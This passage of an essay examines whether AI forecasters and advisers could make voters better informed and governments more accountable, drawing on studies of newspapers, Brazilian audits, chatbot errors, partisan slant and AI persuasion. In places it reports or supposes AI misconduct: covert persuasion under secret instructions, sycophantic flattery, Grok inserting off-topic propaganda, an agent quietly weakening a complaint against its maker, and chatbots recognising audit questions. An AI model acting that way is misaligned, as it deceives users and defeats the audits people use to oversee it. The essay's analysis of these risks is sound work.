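Rare events are also hard to score because a good forecast and a falsely certain one can get almost the same Brier score. Boese and colleagues found that a democracy has about a 2 per cent chance each year of starting a substantial decline. At that rate, a forecaster who always said 2 per cent would have an average Brier score of 0.0196, and one who always said zero would score 0.0200, yet only the first forecast gives citizens a reason to support safeguards. Metaculus's logarithmic score penalises false certainty much more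 heavily, but researchers still need many cases to tell a good estimate of a rare risk from a poor one.

Some outcomes are also too vague to score. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, although professional question writers had tried to define the answers in advance. "Will democracy get weaker?" is much harder to settle than a question about car deliveries. A forecaster could instead predict a country's next V-Dem democracy score, but people who distrust V-Dem's methods would not accept that answer.

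A forecast can make itself wrong by changing what people do. If an AI gives a town an 80 per cent chance of flooding and the council responds by building defences that prevent the flood, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though it was useful. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that showing people a candidate's probability of winning made them more certain of the result and less likely to vote in an experimental game. A forecast that one side will win easily could therefore make the race closer.

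The AI could avoid the flood problem by forecasting what will happen if the council does nothing. Residents want to know this, but nobody can check the forecast once the council acts.

### Which political questions have a score

An AI forecaster could give the probability that the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals before Congress, passes by the end of 2027, and anyone could score that forecast. It could also estimate how much the act would delay new models, but checking that estimate would require a good comparison with what would have happened without the act. A forecast of whether the act would prevent a catastrophe would be even harder to check, because catastrophes are rare and a successful law would leave nothing to observe. How much economic growth people should give up for a given reduction in risk is not a forecasting question.

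Forecasts can still help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose a higher minimum wage would raise pay for 100,000 workers and eliminate 3,000 jobs. A voter who opposed it because they expected 30,000 job losses might change their mind after seeing a reliable forecast. Two other voters might accept the forecast and still vote against the policy, one because they think the raises don't justify 3,000 people losing their jobs, and the other because they object to the government setting wages at all.

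## How better-informed voters could strengthen democratic control

An accurate forecast changes what a government does only if the government expects to gain or lose votes over it. That incentive is often weak. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Retrospective voting has this weakness because people who judge a government by how life has gone notice relief payments but not the damage that preparation prevented.

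### Shulman's case for an adviser everyone can trust

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman argued that AI advisers could fix much of this. Many political disputes depend on factual questions that are hard to answer. Suppose the best estimate is that a new bypass has a 70 per cent chance of reducing traffic. Its supporters say it will certainly work, its opponents say it certainly won't, and a voter with twenty minutes to spare cannot tell who is closer to the truth. An AI trained to make accurate predictions could give the voter that estimate.

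The voter also needs a reason to believe that number. Shulman proposes that rival parties check it themselves. Computer scientists on the left and right could each train a model to predict events as accurately as possible, then inspect its inner workings to confirm that its answers match what it internally represents as true. Shulman expects their models to agree, much as scientists of different religions agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. People who can't follow the technical work could still see that political opponents had reached the same result. A newspaper could print that result next to each party's claims, and anyone could catch a politician who misquoted it.

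Politicians would then have more reason to follow good advice. A minister who made an unpopular but sensible decision could cite the adviser and escape some of the blame. Ignoring the advice would be risky, because if things went wrong, the public would know the minister had been warned.

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. Early in the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test while preventing other laboratories from using theirs. The American government later paid companies to mass-produce vaccines before trials had shown they worked, but Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. Officials look foolish if they buy a vaccine that turns out to be useless, but few people blame anyone for deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. A public forecast of those deaths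 would have made it embarrassing for officials to delay as well.

This example looks stronger in hindsight because the vaccines worked. In April 2020 an adviser could only have estimated the odds that a vaccine would work, and a minister who followed the advice might have been unlucky. In that case, the advice would have protected the minister only if voters accepted that a good decision can turn out badly.

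### What 5 per cent of voters could do

In 1980 Ronald Reagan asked Americans whether they were better off than four years earlier. Shulman thinks that if voters could answer even that question reliably, politicians would have a strong incentive to make people better off. An adviser could help voters separate the government's performance from luck. For example, a government may be responsible for a slow rescue after a hurricane, but not for the hurricane itself. Voters could also ask which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own standards.

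Shulman suggests that the political effect could be enormous even if only 5 per cent of voters took such advice seriously and switched parties because of it. In an electorate of 100 voters divided equally between two parties, that would be five people. If those five start out evenly split and all end up on one side, that party wins by 52.5 to 47.5, a margin of 5 points. If all five used to vote for the other party, the result is 55 to 45, a margin of 10. In each of the four American presidential elections from 2012 to 2024, the popular-vote margin was less than 5 points.

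The five have this much influence only if they all get the same answer. They probably would on stopping a pandemic, since nearly everybody gains from that. But if the parties disagree about raising pensions by taxing workers, an honest adviser would recommend different parties to older and younger voters. If three of the five chose one party and two chose the other, the margin would be only 1 point. Such advice is therefore more useful for helping voters punish incompetence than for settling how money is distributed. A tax on AI profits might be an exception, because in an economy with very few owners, almost everyone else could expect to gain from it.

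Voters would also have to look further ahead than the next election. If they ask only how a council's policies will affect them over the next four years, even an honest answer gives the council no reason to build flood defences that will matter in ten. But AI forecasters have almost no track record of predicting that far ahead.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. For example, an opposition party might ask its own AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that such tactics depend on voters blaming the wrong people, so they would be less rewarding if an AI adviser showed voters the real cause. He accepted that many people follow political news to cheer for their side and would not welcome such an adviser, but calculated that the few who want accuracy could decide a close election.

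### Delegates that keep watch between elections

Andrew Hall is more interested in giving each citizen an AI that works for them than in a single trusted adviser. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he compares AI with the printing press, which the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet credited with making modern democracy possible. Printing made information easier to get, but readers still had to find what they needed and make sense of it. Hall expects AI to do much of that work for both voters and officials, though he does not expect intelligence to resolve conflicts over values.

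Hall thinks voters also need help because representatives do much that nobody has time to watch. Suppose a council plans to close a bus route that is worth $50 a year to each of 2,000 passengers. Together they would lose $100,000 a year, but no passenger would spend three evenings reading council papers to save $50. An AI delegate could read the papers for a few cents, warn every passenger and draft their objections. Hall also imagines delegates that track how representatives vote, claim benefits people did not know about and advise people how to vote. Such delegates could weaken lobbyists, who have the most influence on questions that few voters follow.

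AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, suggests that a ballot could have hundreds of questions if AI made each one easy to decide. More speculatively, millions of AI proxies could debate and vote on laws for the people they represent. The excerpt also warns that people develop political opinions by arguing with each other, and could lose the habit if their proxies did it for them. They might also lose touch with the people they would need for a strike or a protest.

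Hall's own experiments suggest that AI is not ready to represent anyone unsupervised. Agents that he and his colleagues gave repetitive, grinding tasks were more likely to voice Marxist grievances, whatever the views of the person they worked for. Another system matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse its recommendation. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they achieved almost nothing. He therefore suggests first using AI representatives where mistakes would do little harm, such as at school board meetings.

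AI can also help people reach agreement before they vote. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain. Each member wrote down an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticized that statement, and the AI revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

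That is a modest lead over human mediators, but an AI could serve thousands of groups at once. Getting a group's agreed statement acted on is harder than getting the group to agree. Participants in these experiments had little at stake, and nobody had to act on their conclusions. Even if a thousand groups agreed to tax AI profits, a legislature would still have to pass the tax.

### What newspapers did for American voters

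Nobody has tested an adviser like Shulman's in a real election, so the best evidence comes from older ways of informing voters. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) relies on the fact that American newspaper markets happen to match some congressional districts better than others. Newspapers sell mainly around their home cities, while district boundaries follow political considerations. In Missouri, 93 per cent of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived in the state's north-western district, but only 18 per cent of *The Kansas City Star*'s did. A newspaper has more reason to write about a representative if most of its readers live in that representative's district.

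Snyder and Strömberg gave each county a score from 0 to 1. For each newspaper, they multiplied its share of local sales by the share of its readers who lived in the congressional district, then added up the results. If two-thirds of the papers sold in a county come from a publisher with 90 per cent of its readers in the district, and the rest from one with 30 per cent, the score is 0.7. They calculated a similar score for whole districts. These differences separated places with a score of 1 from places with a score of 0:

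- A typical newspaper published about 50 more articles a year about the representative.
- Voters were about 28 percentage points more likely to be able to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. Overall, 31 per cent could.
- Representatives appeared as witnesses at about 1.5 more congressional hearings in each two-year term, compared with an average of 3.8.
- The gap between Democratic and Republican representatives' voting records was about 25 per cent narrower.
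- Counties received about 10 per cent more federal money per person.

Newspapers, rather than a greater interest in politics, probably explain why voters in high-scoring places knew more about their representative. These voters were no better than others at naming their senators or saying which party controlled Congress, and voters' knowledge of their representative also changed when politicians redrew district boundaries.

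The result for federal money is less certain. When Snyder and Strömberg looked only at changes caused by new district boundaries, the estimated effect fell to between 3 and 5 per cent and could no longer be clearly distinguished from chance. More money for one district also doesn't necessarily mean better government, since it may come at the expense of districts with less coverage. That advantage would disappear if AI made everybody equally well informed. Greater independence from party leaders is a more promising result, because representatives of every district could have it at the same time.

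### Audits that cost mayors their jobs

Brazil offers a more direct test of whether voters punish abuse of power. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each to check how it had spent federal money. In São Francisco do Conde, the auditors found that the town had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The construction company had given the mayor an apartment. The government put the findings online and sent them to the media.

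Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 towns whose mayors were eligible for a second term. The lottery sent auditors to some towns before the local elections of October 2004 and to others afterwards, so Ferraz and Finan could compare equally corrupt towns where voters did and did not know about the corruption. Where auditors found two violations, publishing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, from about 41 per cent to 34. Where they found three, publishing it reduced the mayor's chance by almost 14 points.

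Voters used the audit reports to reward mayors as well as to punish them. In towns with a local radio station, a report of two violations reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. The audits made no significant difference to re-election when averaged over all towns. Voters already expected some corruption, so only reports that were worse than expected hurt the mayor.

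### Leaflets that changed nothing

Charities and aid donors often try to get similar results by sending information directly to voters. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a coordinated test of this approach. Researchers planned seven randomized trials and completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. They agreed on their methods in advance and promised to publish the results whatever they were.

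In the two months before an election, the researchers gave some voters information about their politicians' performance through leaflets, text messages or videos. Voters had much to learn, since the correlation between their beliefs about a politician's performance and the official or expert assessment was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The information made almost no difference. Support for the politician in office rose by 0.6 percentage points among voters who received good news and by 0.4 points among those who received bad news, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. On average, voters did not change their views of how honest or hard-working the politician was.

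These results conflict with Brazil's audits less than they seem to, because Dunning and colleagues measured votes, while Ferraz and Finan measured who won. Suppose that 7 in 100 mayors would have won by less than 4 points. If 2 per cent of voters switched to the challenger, all seven would lose. The Metaketa trials could reliably detect an effect only if it changed about 5 votes in every 100. Given their margin of error, bad news could have reduced politicians' support by almost 3 points, which is less than Shulman's 5 per cent but enough to decide some elections.

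### Why it matters who else knows

The way voters received the information probably explains much of the remaining difference. In one of the Metaketa trials, Brazilian voters learned privately whether an auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts. This was close to the information that Ferraz and Finan studied, also in Brazil, but it had no clear effect. The earlier audits, by contrast, reached whole towns through the radio, and politicians campaigned on them. In Viçosa, the challenger publicized the report with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre, and won by 200 votes.

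Public information helps voters act together. Suppose 40 voters support a corrupt mayor, while 60 want a new one but are divided equally between two challengers. The mayor wins by 40 votes to 30 and 30. A leaflet about the mayor's corruption may not change the result, because the 60 already oppose the mayor and don't know what the others have read. If they all hear the story on the radio and talk about it the next day, they can agree to support the same challenger. In *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*, Arias, Balán and colleagues present evidence from Mexico that news of wrongdoing can help voters in close-knit communities coordinate in this way.

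Voters can also stay loyal to a bad politician because they fear acting alone. *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2019) considers places where a community gets resources only if enough of its members vote the right way. A voter there may prefer a better candidate but stay with the old one because everybody else seems likely to. Adida and colleagues argue that information changes votes only if people care about it and expect others to act on it.

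The strongest test of this idea took place on Facebook. Before Mexico's 2018 elections, a campaign group paid for 26-second video ads about irregularities in towns' spending. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have ads aimed at none, 20 per cent or 80 per cent of their electorate. They compared both the targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods in municipalities with ads to the municipalities without ads. The table shows the effects on parties whose mayors had few or no irregularities.

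| Share of the electorate that the ads targeted | Gain in targeted neighbourhoods | Gain in other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 2–3 percentage points | Close to zero |
| 80 per cent | 7–8 percentage points | Almost as large as in targeted ones |

Only about 15 per cent of adults in targeted neighbourhoods watched even three seconds of an ad. If nobody else had changed their vote, about half of those viewers would have had to switch parties to produce a gain of 7 or 8 points. It is much more likely that the viewers told other people. The effect was also larger in places where more residents were friends with each other on Facebook.

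However, the ads did not significantly reduce support for the worst mayors' parties. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that voters may already have known about the problems or decided to support the new party that swept the 2018 elections. The three Metaketa trials that tried public delivery also found a large effect for good news, driven mostly by one trial, and none for bad news. Removing bad politicians matters most when democracy is in danger, and the evidence that information helps voters do this relies heavily on Brazil's audits.

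These findings suggest which kind of AI adviser would have political influence. Shulman imagines one whose answers everybody knows, which would work like the radio reports in Brazil. A chatbot that answers each person separately in private is more like a leaflet, because even if it were more accurate than the radio, its users might never find out that thousands of their neighbours had heard the same thing.

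### What people learn from chatbots and how many ask

So far, chatbots seem to teach people about politics roughly as well as a search engine does. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a web search. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and afterwards. Among chatbot users, agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones. Among people who searched, it rose by 0.08 and fell by 0.10, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and searchers about 20.

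*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports similar results for Americans in two experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but largely no more than people who used Google. Trials of chatbots designed to help people choose a party are less informative. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), participants typically answered 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood politics better afterwards, but people who liked AI were more likely to report learning something. A quiz is a better test, because people can become more confident without learning anything. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) therefore measures knowledge and confidence separately, in experiments in the United States and India.

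These results fall well short of Shulman's hopes, but they may understate what AI can now do. Luettgau and colleagues used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were much weaker than today's. Their participants also looked up facts that were already online. AI may help more with questions a search engine cannot answer, such as how a party's housing plan would affect a particular family's rent. No trial has yet measured whether such advice changes how people vote, or whether they are later glad of the change.

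Enough people now consult AI about politics for it to affect close elections. In a survey just after Britain's 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues found that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information, although only 9 per cent named chatbots when asked about their sources. About 40 per cent of those who had used one this way thought it had affected their voting intentions. That is about 5 per cent of the electorate, the same share as in Shulman's example. But for most of them, the effect was encouragement to vote, which doesn't show whether they changed parties.

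In the United States, 8 per cent of adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), which reports on an October survey of 5,273 people. Candidates' positions and fact-checking were among the most common subjects. Some voters also asked AI which candidate to choose, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). McQue reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots also got facts about voting wrong, so these voters were taking a risk.

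*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that politics accounts for only 3 to 4 per cent of conversations in two large collections of chats, and that most of these are practical requests rather than expressions of opinion. Political conversations make up a larger share in countries with less free media. Chatbots may therefore be most useful to people who cannot easily get political information elsewhere, but many of those people live under governments they cannot vote out.

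### When advice adds to control and when it cannot

Information and leverage depend on each other. Suppose a government values staying in office at 100 and could gain 10 by doing some AI companies a favour at the public's expense. If voters barely notice, the favour lowers its chance of re-election by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 5, so the favour is worth doing. Well-informed voters might lower that chance by 20 points, an expected loss of 20, so the government refuses.

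This assumes that a government that loses an election has to leave. If defeat would force it out only 40 per cent of the time, the expected cost falls from 20 to 8, and the favour is worth doing again. In general, the government refuses when

p × d × V > B,

where p is the chance that a defeat actually removes the government, d is how much the favour lowers its chance of winning, V is the value of office and B is the benefit of the favour. Better information increases d. Economic leverage helps to keep p high, because a government that ignores an election needs people to keep working, paying taxes and obeying orders.

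In this example, a government facing poorly informed voters does the favour even if it is certain to leave after a defeat, so leverage alone does not protect the public. With well-informed voters, it refuses as long as p is above 50 per cent, so better information can make up for some lost leverage. As p approaches zero, no amount of information is enough. The case for AI advisers is therefore strongest where governments still leave when they lose, as they do in most rich democracies today.

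Information can also help keep p high. After a stolen election, officials and soldiers have to decide whom to obey, and each tries to guess what the others will do. If a source that both parties trust showed within hours that someone had falsified the count, an officer who wanted to refuse orders could expect many colleagues to know it too. Radio had the same advantage over leaflets. But such a source would have no effect on machines that simply obeyed the government.

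Better-informed voters could put elections at greater risk. A government that used to get away with doing favours would now expect to lose office over them, so it would have more to gain from rigging the vote or refusing to leave.

Rulers would have AI advisers too, and perhaps better ones. Shulman expects national leaders to be among the first to get advice they can trust, because they can have allies build and check the systems. He says an AI adviser could have warned China's leaders about COVID-19 before local officials could play down the outbreak. Chinese citizens would have been safer, but they would have had no more say in how the country was run. An unelected ruler could also use an adviser to find the smallest concession that would prevent a revolt.

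Shulman does not claim that good advice alone could protect democracy. In the same interview, he said that automated forces should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to, under rules that no single party can change. Without such safeguards, citizens could be better informed than ever and still have no way to remove their government.

Advice may therefore be most valuable while people still have leverage. American dockworkers and screenwriters won limits on automation because employers still needed them. Suppose a union of insurance clerks learns from an AI forecast that software will probably be able to do their jobs in five years. In the first year, the clerks can still strike for a share of the company's profits or a seat on its board, and join other workers in pressing for new laws. By the fifth year, they might have little left to bargain with, however well they understand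 their position.

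## How AI advice to voters could mislead or be captured

A forecast that software will take the insurance clerks' jobs in five years helps them only if it is roughly right. If their AI adviser predicted twenty years instead, they might put off striking until a strike no longer cost the company much. The error might be accidental, but the firm that built the adviser might also sell software to insurers and gain from the delay.

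Mistakes weaken the case for AI advisers, but deliberately slanted advice that voters trust could reverse it. In the example of a government that could gain 10 by doing some AI companies a favour, informing voters raised the loss it could expect from 5 to 20, so it refused. If AI advisers were often wrong, the expected loss might rise only to 8. The government would still do the favour, and voters would be little better off than before. But if the companies slanted the advice so that the favour improved the government's chances of re-election, a benefit worth perhaps 5, the government would gain 15 in all, and voters would have done better without an adviser.

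### Wrong dates and wrong parties

Chatbots made many mistakes about how to vote in the 2026 midterms. The Dewey Square Group tested seven of them for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that real voters ask. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes McQue's report for NPR, 13.9 per cent of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

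Anthropic replied that the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Other tests also found frequent errors, though their figures are not directly comparable. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12 per cent could have seriously misled voters. One model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a test by Forum AI in May, nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained a factual error.

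These mistakes are the easiest to fix because the correct information already exists. In October Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Reliable data can also help voters choose candidates, although no database can establish how a candidate will govern. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI guide based on the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. They chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than did voters who used their usual sources.

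Advice about which party to choose can go wrong in less obvious ways. During Japan's 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models to advise 36,300 invented voters. All five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9 per cent of lower-house seats, to voters with left-wing views. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although two other parties held equally left-wing positions on this and other issues. The most powerful models available in March showed the same pattern.

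Miyazaki and Hall attribute the shift towards the Communist Party to what the models could read. The party's website and newspaper are free and open to AI, while major Japanese newspapers block it. When asked directly, the models often classified the party's site as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two versions of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers and still shifted towards the Communists the most.

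The Japanese result is more worrying than a wrong deadline because the models all made the same mistake. Suppose 5,000 of a district's 100,000 voters follow AI advice, and 500 of them vote for a party that is wrong by their own standards. If the mistakes are random, each of two parties wrongly gains about 250 votes, and the errors cancel out. If all 500 votes go to the same party, the margin moves by 1,000 votes, or 1 percentage point.

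It also exposes a weakness in using competing advisers as a safeguard. Shulman treats agreement between rival companies' models as a sign that they are right, but the models may agree because they draw on the same web pages. His advisers would at least be trained to predict events, and those predictions can be checked against what happens, but a recommendation to vote for a party can't be checked this way.

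European tests suggest that some of the slant is more general. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) compared models' answers with German parties' positions on 38 political statements and found that the answers matched left-wing parties more than 75 per cent of the time on average. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test in which every chatbot landed at or left of the centre. Yet in Japan, three of the five models most often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when given no information about a voter's opinions. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore make some of them more slanted.

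Companies often respond by telling their chatbots not to recommend candidates, but this doesn't work reliably. NPR asked five chatbots for advice on New York races on behalf of invented liberal and conservative voters. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates after NPR said the voter was in a hurry or pressed them.

Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) instead proposes an adviser that accepts the voter's values but checks the candidates' claims. If a candidate promises cheaper housing, the adviser should look at how that candidate has voted on housing. This would make it harder for a party to win recommendations by publishing attractive promises. Such checking would work less well for newcomers, who have no record, and in local races that journalists barely cover.

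### Why open persuasion works better than hidden persuasion

AI can also change what voters want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI and skilled people do this. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table compares the average change in their ratings with the average change among people who chatted about something neutral.

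| Persuader | Change towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Debaters coached using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
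| AI without those limits | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made only about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when an AI or a person was misleading them.

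In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. But when the researchers asked people about the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving had disappeared within about five months.

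People were paid to take part in these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot and then used it for another eight. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

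Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise scale that combined three questions, hidden persuasion had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Hidden persuasion rarely had a chance to work. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. But this explains only part of why hidden persuasion had a smaller effect than open conversation. If the whole effect came from people who received the arguments, the effect on them would be twice the average, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

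The hidden arguments were also much weaker. A typical one took up 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation, which left far less room for the large number of claims that makes AI persuasive. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had seen their last hidden argument days or weeks earlier. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 3 would remain after ten months.

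A company could make hidden persuasion stronger by having its chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest outside audits, in which researchers regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. These audits would probably catch a crude campaign, but they would be less likely to catch a chatbot that used its memory of each user to tailor the slant of its answers, or one that recognized the auditors' questions.

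Chatbots can also influence voters who ask them for advice. In late September, only 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day, the share about elections or voting was more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. They often know little about these contests, so they would be unlikely to question a slanted answer.

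If both parties in an election use equally persuasive AI systems, their efforts may largely cancel out, and voters may even learn something if the claims are accurate. Persuasive AI is most dangerous when one side controls the system most people consult, because the other side then has no equal chance to reply.

### Whether voters will choose advisers that agree with them

Voters could also mislead themselves by choosing an AI that tells them what they want to hear. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman pointed out that hardly anyone wants open propaganda, and that even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people do seem to prefer news that supports their side. Rather than asking an AI to lie to them, they might ask it to help them stay true to their party or religion. Such an AI could reason normally about a leaky tap but very differently about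 whether the party's tax policy works. It might begin by steering its user away from thinking about how it was set up.

AI would also make propaganda easier to produce. Very few scientists will defend the idea that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so people who promote it can produce only so much convincing material. With AI, they could produce as much as they liked. Shulman thinks AI will make public knowledge either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

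Americans say they would like less slanted answers to political questions, according to *Building Political Superintelligence*, but in practice users can prefer AI that flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and people in early trials had seemed to like the new version. In experiments that year by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people discussed personal conflicts with either a flattering AI or one that challenged them. Those who used the flattering AI rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

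People will put up with some disagreement. In the donation experiment, they rated the AI as more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, although both asked them for money. In the study by Velez and colleagues, users came to like a chatbot less when it argued against them. But no group had a chatbot that secretly agreed with them, so we can't tell whether users disliked the bias or the disagreement.

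Voters who want accurate advice may still fail to recognize it. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Published track records would help, since voters could see which adviser had forecast best without having to judge its arguments. But these records mostly cover events that happen within months, so an adviser could predict interest rates well and still mislead people about the effects of a tax. Voters looking for comfort rather than accuracy could also ignore the records.

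AI advisers that tell voters what they want to hear would usually weaken the case for informed voters but not defeat it. Committed partisans who chose such an adviser would often have chosen a newspaper that did the same, and Shulman's argument holds if only a small share of voters care about accuracy. These advisers could do more damage in a disputed election. If each side's adviser told its users that their candidate had won, officials and soldiers would find it harder to agree on whom to obey, and a losing government could use that confusion to stay in office.

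### Who can change the adviser

Hall asks readers to imagine telling their AI agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. The agent might do as they ask, or it might do what the company would prefer. It could write a weak complaint or leave out the best evidence instead of refusing, and a user who relied on it for such things might never notice.

An AI company can change the advice its chatbot gives at any time, for every user at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about subjects such as baseball. People noticed immediately because the claims were out of place. A company that wanted to influence opinion about itself would need to slant only the few answers that affected its business, and could do so far less obviously.

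AI companies already have interests in elections. In New York's Democratic primary, OpenAI's president helped fund the network opposing Alex Bores, and Anthropic gave money to the other side. Voters who asked ChatGPT or Claude about Bores were therefore using a product from a company with a stake in the result, directly or through its president. There is no evidence that either chatbot slanted its answers, but voters had no easy way to check.

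This could turn AI advice from a check on techno-oligarchy into a source of its power. If people no longer have economic leverage, the vote is their main remaining leverage against the owners of AI, and they would be asking those owners' products how to use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that giving everyone equal access would not solve this, because the supplier could still decide which positions its models argue for.

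An AI adviser might mislead voters most effectively without saying anything false. If a voter asked about a tax on AI profits, the adviser could explain that companies might move abroad and that some earlier taxes had disappointed, without mentioning the taxes that had worked. Shulman suggests testing whether a text leaves its readers with false beliefs about questions that have known answers. For example, auditors could ask people how much a past tax raised, once before they talk to the adviser and once after. This wouldn't work for a proposed tax, which has no results to check.

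Hall also suggests a legal duty to the user, like the one a lawyer owes a client, with technical safeguards that would reveal violations. A client can sue a lawyer who secretly works for the other side, and a user should be able to sue an AI company that does the same. The strength of this protection would depend on people's ability to detect a breach and the courts' willingness to act on it. Companies' own written principles offer less protection because, as Hall points out, the same company writes, interprets and enforces them, and can change them at any time. Hall, who is a paid adviser to Meta, suggests that companies could promise to accept outside control if their competitors do too.

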